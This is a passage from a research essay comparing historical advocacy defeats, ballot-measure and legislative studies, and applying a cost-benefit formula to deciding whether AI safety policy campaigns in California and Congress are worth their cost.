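The histories so far cover twelve defeats or groups of defeats. In nine of them the same cause later won something, though in Denver and Sacramento it won much less than campaigners had first asked for. We can't infer from this how often defeats lead to victories, because most of these campaigns are famous for what came afterwards, but we can compare the cases with one another. The table gives each margin as the gap between the two sides in percentage points.

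| Defeat | Years to next attempt | Margin | Capacity reused | Opponents' gains | Outcome | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii marriage case, 1998 | 3 (Massachusetts lawsuit) | Wide | Network of lawyers and groups | Federal and state bans | Marriage in Massachusetts, 2003 | Most of the network predates the defeat |
| Maine marriage vote, 2009 | 3 | 6 | Volunteers, research on voters | Three-year delay | Won, 2012 | Opinion rose nationwide |
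| California smoking votes, 1978 and 1980 | 2, then under 1 | 9 and 7 | Leaders, mailing list, draft law | Practice in ballot fights | City laws from 1981 | Such laws were already spreading |
| National tobacco bill, 1998 | 11 to a law | Short of 60 Senate votes | Terms of the 1997 settlement | Eleven years without FDA rules | Law, 2009 | Philip Morris backed the new law |
| California suffrage, 1896 | 15 | 10 | Knowledge of where opposition was strongest | None clear | Won, 1911 | Reformers took over the legislature |
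| New York suffrage, 1915 | 2 | 14 | District organization | None clear | Won, 1917 | Women's war work |
| Suffrage in three other eastern states, 1915 | No second vote | 6 to 30 | Massachusetts campaigners | Five-year wait in two states | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | Victories elsewhere |
| Knights of Labor, 1886–87 | None on that scale | No vote | Miners' branches | Stronger employers and old parties | Collapsed | Employers' power, whatever members believed |
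| Denver animal measures, 2024 | 2 | 28 and 16 | Organization, lessons on wording | Allies, hired lobbyists | Foie gras ban, 2026 | A far easier target |
| Sonoma County Measure J, 2024 | None yet | 70 | None shown | A lopsided vote to cite | Open | Too early to say |
| SB 1047, 2024 | Under 1 | Vetoed after passing | Author, allies, text | Somewhat earlier organizing | Weaker law, 2025 | Wiener dropped what opponents disliked |
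| Pause letter, 2023 | About 2.5 | No vote | Some signers, subscriber list | Perhaps a reason to call advocates extreme | No pause | Events of 2026 explain later calls |

The margin of a defeat was a poor predictor of what happened next. Pennsylvania's suffragists came closer than New York's in 1915 but never got another referendum, and Michigan's nearly won in 1912 but lost heavily five months later.

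### Conditions that may matter

Campaigners can use what a defeat leaves behind only if they get another chance. Pennsylvania and New York provide the best evidence, because the five-year rule that held Pennsylvania back had nothing to do with how good its campaign was. The tobacco campaigns are similar, since California's campaigners could try hundreds of city councils while the national groups had only Congress. But Pennsylvania's women could vote by 1920 anyway, so a group with no second chance can still benefit if others win elsewhere.

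Keeping the same people helped in New York, in California's cities and with SB 1047, but it wasn't always necessary. Most of California's suffragists drifted into other work after 1896, and a new leader revived the cause ten years later. Denver's animal advocates lost most of their volunteers but recruited enough new ones for the foie gras campaign. Newcomers won California's tobacco tax in 1988 with help from the earlier smoking campaigns' mailing list. A few experienced leaders, or a list that others can use, may therefore be worth more than a large group of volunteers who all stay.

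Nearly all the campaigners who won on a later attempt had studied the loss and changed something. Maine's talked about love, New York's collected a million women's signatures, and Denver's chose a simpler measure. This agrees with McCammon's finding that suffragists were more likely to adopt new tactics after a defeat. But campaigners who lost again had often changed things too. California's Proposition 10 fixed most of the objections voters had heard to Proposition 5, and its share of the vote was one point higher. We also hear about these changes mostly from winners, who like to think their ideas made the difference.

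A winnable venue helps, but campaigners have to recognize it beforehand. The Californians knew a city council might pass their smoking ordinance because Berkeley's had already passed one. Denver's animal advocates had similar evidence from Boulder about fur but still lost. Moving to an easier venue or target may also mean winning less, as it did with foie gras.

Finally, opinion or events moved in the campaigners' favor before most of the later victories. Support for same-sex marriage was rising by about two points a year. Reformers who favored women's suffrage took over California's government in 1910. New York is a partial exception, because support for suffrage there grew much faster than in other states that voted in 1917. Denver's foie gras ban is another, because the campaigners picked a practice that most voters already disliked and so did not need opinion to change. Opinion moved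 against the Knights, as public hostility to unions grew after the Haymarket bomb.

Most of the later winners met at least four of these five conditions, so we can't tell from the table which ones mattered most. To find out, we need to study many more defeats, including forgotten ones.

### Ballot measures that came back

Towns across the United States regularly ask voters for money to buy and protect open land. *The aftermath of ballot box success and failure* (Gill, Lang and Pearson-Merkowitz, 2023) covers 1,640 such votes in 1,031 towns and cities between 1988 and 2012. Unlike the famous histories, it includes places that voted once and never tried again.

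The researchers compared towns where the first measure barely passed with towns where it barely failed, a method called regression discontinuity. Luck may well have decided the result in votes that close, whereas a town that passes a measure easily probably differs in many ways from one that rejects it heavily. As a check, the researchers looked at towns within five percentage points of the threshold and found that those that passed the measure and those that rejected it had similar populations. If the two groups then behave differently, the result of the vote is the likely cause.

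Towns that narrowly lost a vote later held about 0.5 more votes and passed about 0.28 more measures than towns that narrowly won. Second attempts succeeded about half the time, and suffragists also won half of their repeat votes from 1910 on. So a narrow defeat did not usually discourage people from trying again, and voters often reversed it.

But the narrow winners had already passed one measure. If we count that one, the losers were still about 0.72 measures behind on average (1 minus 0.28), having made up a little over a quarter of what they had lost. Even when voters later reverse a defeat, the losers only draw level with people who won the first time, and they do so years later.

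Gill and colleagues also checked whether the losers came back with a different proposal, such as asking for less money, moving the vote to another election date, or replacing a tax with a bond. The researchers found no consistent pattern in these changes. Voters seemed to respond well to revised measures, but towns chose whether to revise, and those that did may have been better organized anyway.

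The study has a more basic limit as a test of losing forward, because every town in it held a vote. It therefore compares losing with winning, not with staying off the ballot. Local land measures also attract little attention, and few of their supporters face an opponent like the tobacco industry.

The evidence from school districts is less encouraging. Bowers and Lee (2013), in *Carried or Defeated?*, examined all 2,224 bonds that Texas school districts proposed from 1997 to 2009. Because a district can hold a second vote on a bond only if the first one failed, they estimated the chance of passing at each attempt among only the bonds that reached it. Bonds were most likely to pass on the first attempt, even after the researchers adjusted for differences between districts and proposals. Earlier research on 789 Michigan bonds had found the same, but a smaller Michigan study found that the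 number of attempts made no difference.

These results don't show that losing once makes voters more hostile, because popular bonds pass the first time and drop out of the comparison, leaving mostly less popular ones for a second vote. The researchers could adjust for a district's wealth or the age of its residents, but not for everything that makes a particular proposal unpopular. The suffrage votes may have the opposite bias, toward states where support was already high. Comparing first and second attempts without allowing for this selection can make defeat look either harmful or helpful.

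### Donations after small gains and losses

Donors gave much more to the marriage campaign after Proposition 8, but one movement's experience may not be typical. In *The Power of Incremental Outcomes*, Devashree Gupta (2010) studied how small gains and losses that did not settle the death penalty debate affected public donations to American groups opposed to the death penalty, and the groups' subsequent program spending. Both gains and losses had significant effects. After a gain, donations and program spending first rose and later fell.

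The pattern also depended on the venue. Gains in formal institutions, such as courts, led income to rise and fall at different rates than gains elsewhere did. A group's choice between a lawsuit and a public campaign may therefore also affect its future income.

This complicates James Ozden's argument that one victory brings in support for the next campaign. A victory may do so only for a while, perhaps because donors conclude that the work is going well without them. The finding also means that a group can't judge a win or a loss by donations in the following month. But Gupta's evidence comes from a single movement, and money is only one kind of capacity.

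### What happens to failed bills

Most bills fail, so an advocate whose bill dies has had an ordinary experience. LegBranch's *Machine learning improves our understanding of how laws are made* reports that about 300 of the 10,000 bills introduced in a typical Congress become law. *Describing the Data* reports that about three quarters of bills fail in state legislatures controlled by one party, and nearly 90 percent fail where two parties share control.

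Failed campaigns often leave little behind. Burstein, Froese and Bauldry (2005), in *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals*, drew a random sample of 60 proposals from the Congress of 1989–90 and traced each one through any other Congress that considered a nearly identical bill. They found that proposals generally stay on the agenda for only a short time. *Bill Reintroduction in the U.S. House* (2025), which covers 2003 to 2023, finds that members are more likely to reintroduce a failed bill if it had many cosponsors or attracted public attention.

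Even so, *The Legislative Recycling Bin*, a study of the House of Representatives from 1979 to 2015, found that a substantial share of bills had appeared in an earlier Congress or would appear in a later one, and that these bills were less likely to succeed than others. As with school bonds, this may be because the easy ones had already passed. Some sponsors also reintroduce a bill for reasons other than passing it. But the result fits poorly with the idea that each attempt generally makes the next one more likely to work.

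A bill can also fail while its contents become law. In *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014) looked for earlier versions of the text of the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law of 2010. They split every bill from the Congress that passed it into sections and searched for sections that shared several runs of ten words. They then scored each pair with an algorithm designed to compare genetic sequences. It added points for matching characters and subtracted points for mismatches and gaps, so a lightly edited passage could still count as a match. They also labeled thousands of matches by hand to train a program to filter out standard clauses that appear in many bills.

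Of the law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched text in 204 bills that members had introduced earlier. Only four of those bills became law themselves. For example, the rule that employers must give nursing mothers time and a private place to express milk came from a Senate bill that never got out of committee. Useful text can also pass without its author supporting the final law. Democrats kept disclosure rules for nursing homes that the Republican senator Charles Grassley had worked on for years, even though he opposed the law.

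These figures overstate how much lost campaigns contributed to the law. The 204 bills include four large ones that congressional committees had produced for the same health reform, so many of the matches are with earlier drafts of the bill that won. A better figure is 124, the number of sections that matched other bills published before those committee versions. Wilkerson and colleagues also acknowledge that shared text can't prove that one bill influenced another. They searched only one Congress, so we can't learn from their results how long a draft stays useful.

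Copying whole bills into larger ones is common. Casas, Denny and Wilkerson (2020) call these bills "hitchhikers" in *More Effective Than We Thought*, and LegBranch reports their finding that about half of the bills that became law over two decades did so inside another bill. Volden, Wiseman and colleagues find in *Effective Lawmaking Behind the Scenes* that bills now become law this way more often than on their own. But these are mostly victories that official records list as failures, since a sponsor whose whole bill becomes law a few months later inside a defense bill has not really lost.

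There is some evidence on the other side from state legislatures. *Strategic failure?*, a research poster by d'Urso, compared the text of more than 12,000 state immigration bills from 1990 to 2016 and found that language from failed bills seldom appeared in successful ones. Exceptions included a 2015 Kansas bill that died in committee and shared 92 percent of its language with one that passed. The method compared whole bills, so it could easily miss a single borrowed section. It also counted vetoed bills as successes, a group that would include SB 1047. The work is preliminary, but it is a good reason not to assume that the Affordable Care Act was typical. That act was a huge law written in a hurry, so it had more room for other people's text than most laws do.

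### Ten movements that won

Bridgespan, a consulting firm for donors and charities, studied ten major changes in American national policy, including women's suffrage, same-sex marriage and disability rights. In *Betting on the Tortoise*, Foster, Solomon and colleagues (2024) report that each big win followed, on average, at least 40 smaller ones over about 25 years (25 to 30 in their web summary, *Policy Incrementalism*). They conclude that donors should support patient campaigns that collect small victories, usually in cities and states first.

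The researchers chose ten movements that had won, so we can't tell from their study whether ten of every twelve such movements succeed or ten of every thousand. To find out, we would need to know how many movements won 40 small victories and then got no further. The Knights of Labor, for example, also had a run of local successes, when labor parties they backed took over town governments.

Counting only movements that won also makes the wait look shorter than it is. The average leaves out a movement that has worked for 40 years without a national victory, however long it ends up taking. A donor who reads that big wins take about 25 years might reasonably think a movement in its twentieth year is close to winning, when it may be nowhere near.

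The researchers' definitions also make success look tidier. They start counting when a movement creates an intermediary, their term for an organization that runs its national strategy, rather than when people first began to campaign. For marijuana, they count a president's support for federal decriminalization as the victory, although that is not a law. They also count *Roe v. Wade* as a lasting victory, even though their list includes the opposing movement's victory in *Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization*, the 2022 Supreme Court decision that overturned it.

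Foster and colleagues count 88 smaller victories and at least 23 major setbacks for same-sex marriage. That would mean the movement won far more often than it lost, which fits Evan Wolfson's view that wins matter more than losses. But they also say that supporters lost 30 ballot measures in a row before 2012, so they must have left some defeats out of the 23. Marc Solomon, one of Foster's co-authors, was Freedom to Marry's national campaign director and now works for a firm that runs advocacy campaigns.

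Their best example of losing forward comes from criminal justice. The Sentencing Reform and Corrections Act failed in 2017 despite support from both parties. A year later Congress passed the First Step Act, which included key parts of the failed bill. Public opinion had little time to change between the two votes, so the reused text probably mattered more here than in cases with a longer gap.

Academic research has a similar bias. Amenta, Caren and colleagues reviewed the field in *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (2010) and found mainly case studies of the largest movements. Those studies usually conclude that the movement influenced the policy in question, but they leave open whether movements matter much in general. Amenta and colleagues also note that people may gain things their movement did not cause, and that a movement can "do worse than fail" if it provokes a backlash.

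### Separating capacity from time and opinion

If a campaign loses and later wins, its members may have learned something, or voters may simply have changed their minds. The longer the gap between votes, the harder it is to tell which, because more other things can change in the meantime. California's suffragists waited fifteen years for their second referendum, so their case is less useful for separating the two explanations than New York's, with a gap of two years, or Maine's, with a gap of three.

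In New York, support for women's suffrage rose eleven points between votes. In Ohio it rose three points over the three years to 1917, on a somewhat different question. If New York would otherwise have followed Ohio, its suffragists gained about eight points beyond the general trend, most likely because of their organization. In Maine, support for same-sex marriage rose five or six points, about as much as it did nationally, which suggests the campaign added roughly nothing. In the two best comparisons, then, the estimated benefit of a campaign's capacity ranges from nothing to about eight points.

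Both estimates are rough, and neither measures what the defeat itself contributed. New York's suffragists had built most of their organization before they lost. Maine's campaigners might have lost support without their volunteers, since their opponents were advertising too.

Researchers could get closer to an answer by comparing groups that collected barely enough signatures and then lost the vote with groups that fell just short of the ballot. If the groups that lost a vote were doing better five years later, that would be good evidence for losing forward. The comparison would be less clean than the one for land measures, because a group that sees it is running short can pay for more signatures.

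## When a lost AI safety campaign is worth its cost

AI safety advocates have to choose their campaigns long before anyone finishes a study like that. In the meantime, they can compare the main costs and benefits with a simple formula:

Value of trying now = pW + (1 − p) × s × d × W − c

- p is the chance of winning now.
- W is the value of a win.
- s is the chance that another attempt comes in time to matter.
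- d is the change a defeat makes to the chance of winning that attempt, counting the campaigners' own gains minus their opponents' gains.
- c is the value of the best other use of the same staff and money.

The middle term of the formula is the value of losing forward. As an invented example, suppose a win is worth 100 units, the campaign has a 10 percent chance of winning, and its staff and money could do 12 units of good elsewhere. Suppose also that there is an 80 percent chance of another attempt in time, and that a defeat would raise that attempt's chance of winning by 15 percentage points. The campaign is then worth 10 + 10.8 − 12 = 8.8 units, and more than half of its benefit comes from losing forward. The table changes s and d and keeps everything else the same.

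| Chance of another attempt in time (s) | Effect of a defeat on that attempt (d) | Value of trying now | Chance of winning now needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.15 | 8.8 | 0% |
| 0.3 | +0.15 | About 2 | 8% |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | −9.2 | 19% |
| 0.3 | −0.10 | −4.7 | 15% |

In the first row, even a campaign certain to lose would break even. When little time remains, a defeat has smaller effects, whether good or bad, so the chance of winning now matters more.

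The formula counts a later win as equal to an early one. This is often wrong, as the eleven-year wait for a federal tobacco law showed. If a later win were worth half as much, the first result would fall from 8.8 to 3.4. The formula also gives full credit for an early win even if the campaigners might have won later by waiting. If waiting would have given them a 25 percent chance of winning the later attempt, the first result would fall to 6.8.

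### Is there time for a second attempt?

The AI Futures Project tries to predict when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. For the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he compared actual progress with a scenario the group had published earlier. If AI continued to develop at 75 percent of the scenario's speed, it would reach the milestone in mid-2027, and at 60 percent, in early 2028. One of his co-authors was less confident and saw a 60 percent chance of reaching it by January 2030. All the forecasters assumed that nobody would deliberately slow AI down.

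The researcher Nikola Jurkovic wrote in November 2026 that without a slowdown, the median date for superintelligence might be early 2028. But his forecasts have changed a lot. In February his median for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a less advanced milestone, was the end of 2029, according to a note he added to *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*. By November it was around the end of 2027. Since a careful forecaster's median can move by two years in nine months, advocates should check whether a campaign still looks worthwhile under several values of s.

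Legislative calendars are easier to predict. Moses notes that California laws usually take effect the January after they pass. If a bill failed in 2027 and another passed in 2028, the law would start in January 2029. That is after Kokotajlo's dates for automated coding, though quite possibly before his co-author's. Legislators can make a law take effect sooner by adding an urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote. SB 53 passed both houses by that margin, while SB 1047 fell short of it in the Assembly, so a weaker bill may also take effect sooner.

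Federal law takes longer. In *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, Jason Green-Lowe (2025) estimated that even a bill introduced in May 2025 with massive support would not produce working regulations until about October 2027. Congress would need at least six to nine months to pass it, and an agency would then have to hire staff, write the rules and give companies time to comply. On the same optimistic schedule, a bill introduced in January 2027 would take effect around June 2029. Green-Lowe also thinks the deadline for regulating AI companies may come before superintelligence, because the government could find it hard to regulate companies that its military depends on.

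Advocates may also get only one good opportunity in Congress before the next presidential election. In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, the policy analyst Anton Leicht (2026) predicted a brief chance for legislation once the new Congress met in 2027. He expected that chance to end as the presidential primaries began late that year, because candidates who want to campaign on AI have less reason to settle the issue first. If he is right, advocates whose bill fails in 2027 may have to wait until 2029. He wrote this before the break-in at Hugging Face, which could change the timetable.

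Some legislators also doubt that they can act in time. In September 2026, state legislators including Scott Wiener asked the leading AI companies to set up a framework for pacing themselves (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They said the framework should not replace government action, but they expected AI to advance faster than governments were moving.

### How long capacity lasts

If Jurkovic's estimate of 15 full-time staff in California is about right, a campaign that occupied five people for a year would use a third of that staff. Those people could not spend that year on a different bill or on making sure companies comply with SB 53, so c is high.

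New staff take time to find. Green-Lowe, who led the Center for AI Policy when it lobbied Congress, needed all of 2024 to hire a team of ten. By his count, Meta, OpenAI, Alphabet and Amazon had 299 federal lobbyists that year, though most would have had jobs even without any AI safety bills. He says many people in AI safety will take a job funded by a six- or twelve-month grant, but experienced lobbyists with families and mortgages usually want more security. A group that trains its staff during a losing campaign may therefore be unable to pay them until the next one.

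There seem to be no published figures on turnover among AI safety advocates. Nathan Calvin worked on both SB 1047 and SB 53, but the Center for AI Policy ran out of money and closed. In an earlier appeal for donations, Green-Lowe warned that closing would damage the group's relationships with Congress and make it harder for later advocates to get a hearing. He had a reason to stress this, but congressional staff who have met one group do not automatically trust its successor.

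Some relationships will end soon, because Wiener is going to Congress and Xavier Becerra will replace Gavin Newsom as governor. Advocates spent two years getting to know Wiener's and Newsom's offices and will have to start again with other people in 2027.

The computing threshold in a draft law may go out of date quickly. SB 53 could still use SB 1047's threshold, but Green-Lowe thinks that identifying the most advanced models this way could be meaningless by 2028. His group's own draft would have created an office to update such thresholds. The AI Futures Project also increasingly doubts that the computing power used in training works as a single measure of what a model can do. Rules on whistleblowers or audits should last longer, because they depend less on how companies build AI.

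The historical cases do not give us a value for d, the change in the chance of winning. The two best comparisons show only that the campaigns' capacity added between zero and about eight percentage points to their share of the vote. Eight points would decide a close referendum but not a lopsided one, so a defeat is most useful when the next vote will be close. Campaigners should also lower their estimate of d for every year they expect to wait.

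### Crises and prepared proposals

A crisis can create a second chance earlier than the legislative calendar would. The political scientist John Kingdon argued that major policy changes usually happen when public attention to a problem, a workable proposal and favorable politics come together. He called these moments policy windows. They are brief and hard to predict, which favors people who already have a proposal and know the right officials.

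The blogger gabsherm's *The Pre-Positioning Problem* gives three American examples of legislators using existing proposals after a crisis. In 2008, Congress approved a bank rescue within days, working largely from a three-page proposal the Treasury had written months earlier. After the SolarWinds hack was discovered in 2020, legislators wrote a law on reporting cyberattacks that drew on more than 80 recommendations a commission had published nine months before the discovery. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, surveillance proposals that had lacked support became the core of the Patriot Act within weeks.

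The laws in all three cases came out of relationships inside government, as gabsherm acknowledges, so the cases are weaker evidence about what outside groups can do. The cases also include only crises that led to laws, and we don't know how many prepared proposals went unused after others. But they suggest that a lost campaign can be useful if it leaves a short, tested draft with people who will later take part in the decisions. Gabsherm also explains that this matters more for AI than for most causes, because campaigners can usually lose, regroup and try again while the danger stays about the same, but the danger from AI may grow too fast for that.

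In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, Leicht doubts that AI incidents will help much. He argues that the public ignores near misses, and that investigators may discover AI's role in an attack only after attention has moved on. The first big incident could also concern a side issue, such as fake videos, and legislators might then write laws that do little about the worst risks. He expects later incidents to have less effect because politicians will already have taken positions.

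The events of 2026 count against his first two points. In April Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had found and learned to exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. This was a warning, yet Axios reports that it pushed the Trump administration into acting as the industry's gatekeeper. AI's role in the Hugging Face break-in was also public, because OpenAI disclosed it, and Newsom revived parts of SB 1047 within two months.

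Leicht's worry about the wrong issue has held up better. Sneha Revanur, founder of the advocacy group Encode, told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours that officials became very focused on cyberattacks after the Mythos announcement. She thought they were neglecting fairly easy ways to prepare for biological threats. If an advocate's draft covers only one danger, a crisis may draw attention to a different one.

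### Acting now, preparing or starting small

Green-Lowe argues for acting early mainly because people learn politics by practicing it. Most experts on catastrophic AI risk are computer scientists or philosophers, and he thinks they can't learn to lobby by writing papers, just as a pediatrician can't learn medicine by publishing articles. He also says waiting will not reduce the opposition, because companies will object whenever somebody introduces a serious bill. People who warn about AI for years without proposing a law may also seem insincere. In the formula's terms, he thinks practice makes d positive and opponents gain little from defeating a campaign, since they would have organized anyway.

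This is a good argument for practice but a weaker one for starting campaigns that will probably fail. Green-Lowe himself suggests that inexperienced advocates could begin with less controversial policies, or in state and local politics. He told readers that his group had mainly been trying to get legislation ready for a crisis, and that he had not been especially optimistic about passing it immediately. That strategy is close to what people who favor preparation recommend.

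Jurkovic wants people to act now because he thinks there may be no later attempt. In many scenarios he considers plausible, avoiding catastrophe will require a pause or a drastic slowdown within six to twelve months. He therefore recommends lobbying AI companies and California's state government, and turning to Congress or the president only after an incident roughly ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. If he is right, s is close to zero and the formula reduces to pW − c, so an advocate who accepts his forecast can't justify a likely defeat by what it will build.

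Leicht has argued strongly for preparation since soon after the SB 1047 veto. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) argued that campaigners had used up goodwill on rules for dangers that did not yet exist. Some officials had come to think that AI-designed pathogens were a more urgent threat than the evidence showed, which later hurt the advocates' credibility. SB 1047's opponents now knew one another and would be quicker to organize next time. Leicht thought advocates should have concentrated on government institutes that test AI models, because these build expertise and attract less opposition.

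His prediction about the opposition was partly right. The industry did raise far more money, but the weaker SB 53 met much less formal opposition. The institutes also proved vulnerable, since a later reorganization narrowed the American one's mission. Leicht admits that his argument is less persuasive if dangerous AI arrives suddenly, without smaller incidents first. In that case, s is low and the preparation may never be used.

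Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested* recommends preparing blueprints for a crisis while pursuing whatever is possible now. That makes sense for a large movement, but 15 people in California can't do much of both. More people may join them, since *The bottleneck is political will, not research* reports that AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities.

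Revanur prefers to build up from easier wins. She told Qureshi (2026) that Encode has done well by finding a safety practice that a few AI companies already follow and making it law for all of them. She said that advocates can make things worse by being too aggressive too soon, and that SB 1047 may have done some of this. But she also thinks the failed SB 1047 campaign, which Encode co-sponsored, made SB 53 much easier to pass.

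We can use the formula to compare her approach with a more ambitious one. Suppose a small campaign also costs 12 and has a 60 percent chance of a win worth 20 (these numbers are again invented). With s at 0.8 and d at 0.15, the small campaign is worth about 1 and the ambitious one 8.8. If a defeat instead lowers the chance of a later win by 10 points, the small campaign is worth −0.6 and the ambitious one −9.2. So the small campaign is the safer choice for someone who has little idea what a defeat would do.

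This comparison leaves out the main argument for small wins, that one victory helps bring about the next. James Ozden makes the same argument about animal advocacy. To match the ambitious campaign's 8.8, a small win would have to raise the chance of a later large win by about 16 percentage points. Revanur thinks Illinois legislators felt more comfortable requiring audits because California had already passed a safety law, but nobody has measured the size of this effect. A law that mostly requires what companies already do may also persuade legislators that they have dealt with the problem.

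### What to record and what to keep

Campaigners can judge what a lost campaign built only if they know what they had before it. The table lists what to record when a campaign starts, what to keep if it loses, and what would show a year later that it added nothing.

| | Record before the campaign | Keep after a defeat | Sign that it added nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Experienced staff and active volunteers | Pay for a few leaders, and a written account of what went wrong | No more experienced people than before |
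| Supporters | How many gave money or volunteered in the past year | Regular contact, and an agreement to share the list with allies | No more of them respond than before |
| Allies | Groups and officials who already help | A second contact in each office, in case the first leaves | No new ally joins the next attempt |
| Draft law | Existing drafts, and the clauses the group would give up | The text, with the reason for each clause and the objections to it | Nobody reuses the text or changes a later bill because of it |
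| Support | A poll or vote count on the final wording, and one from a similar place | The same questions a year later | Support grew no faster than in the similar place |
| Opponents | Their staff, money and allies | An updated count | Doesn't apply, but if they gained more than the campaigners did, d was negative |

Campaigners should compare these figures with both the starting point and the trend. They should also decide in advance where they would try next, as the organizers of California's tobacco tax did, and who would take over the list and the draft if their group closed.

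It also helps to write down p, s, d and c before the campaign, with a reason for each. Pro-Animal Future, for example, misjudged Denver's fur ban, which gave it good reason to trust its next estimate less. A group that gives itself an even chance in each of five separate campaigns would lose all five about 3 percent of the time if its estimates were right. If it does lose all five, it has either been very unlucky or is overestimating p, and it should lower p before planning a sixth.
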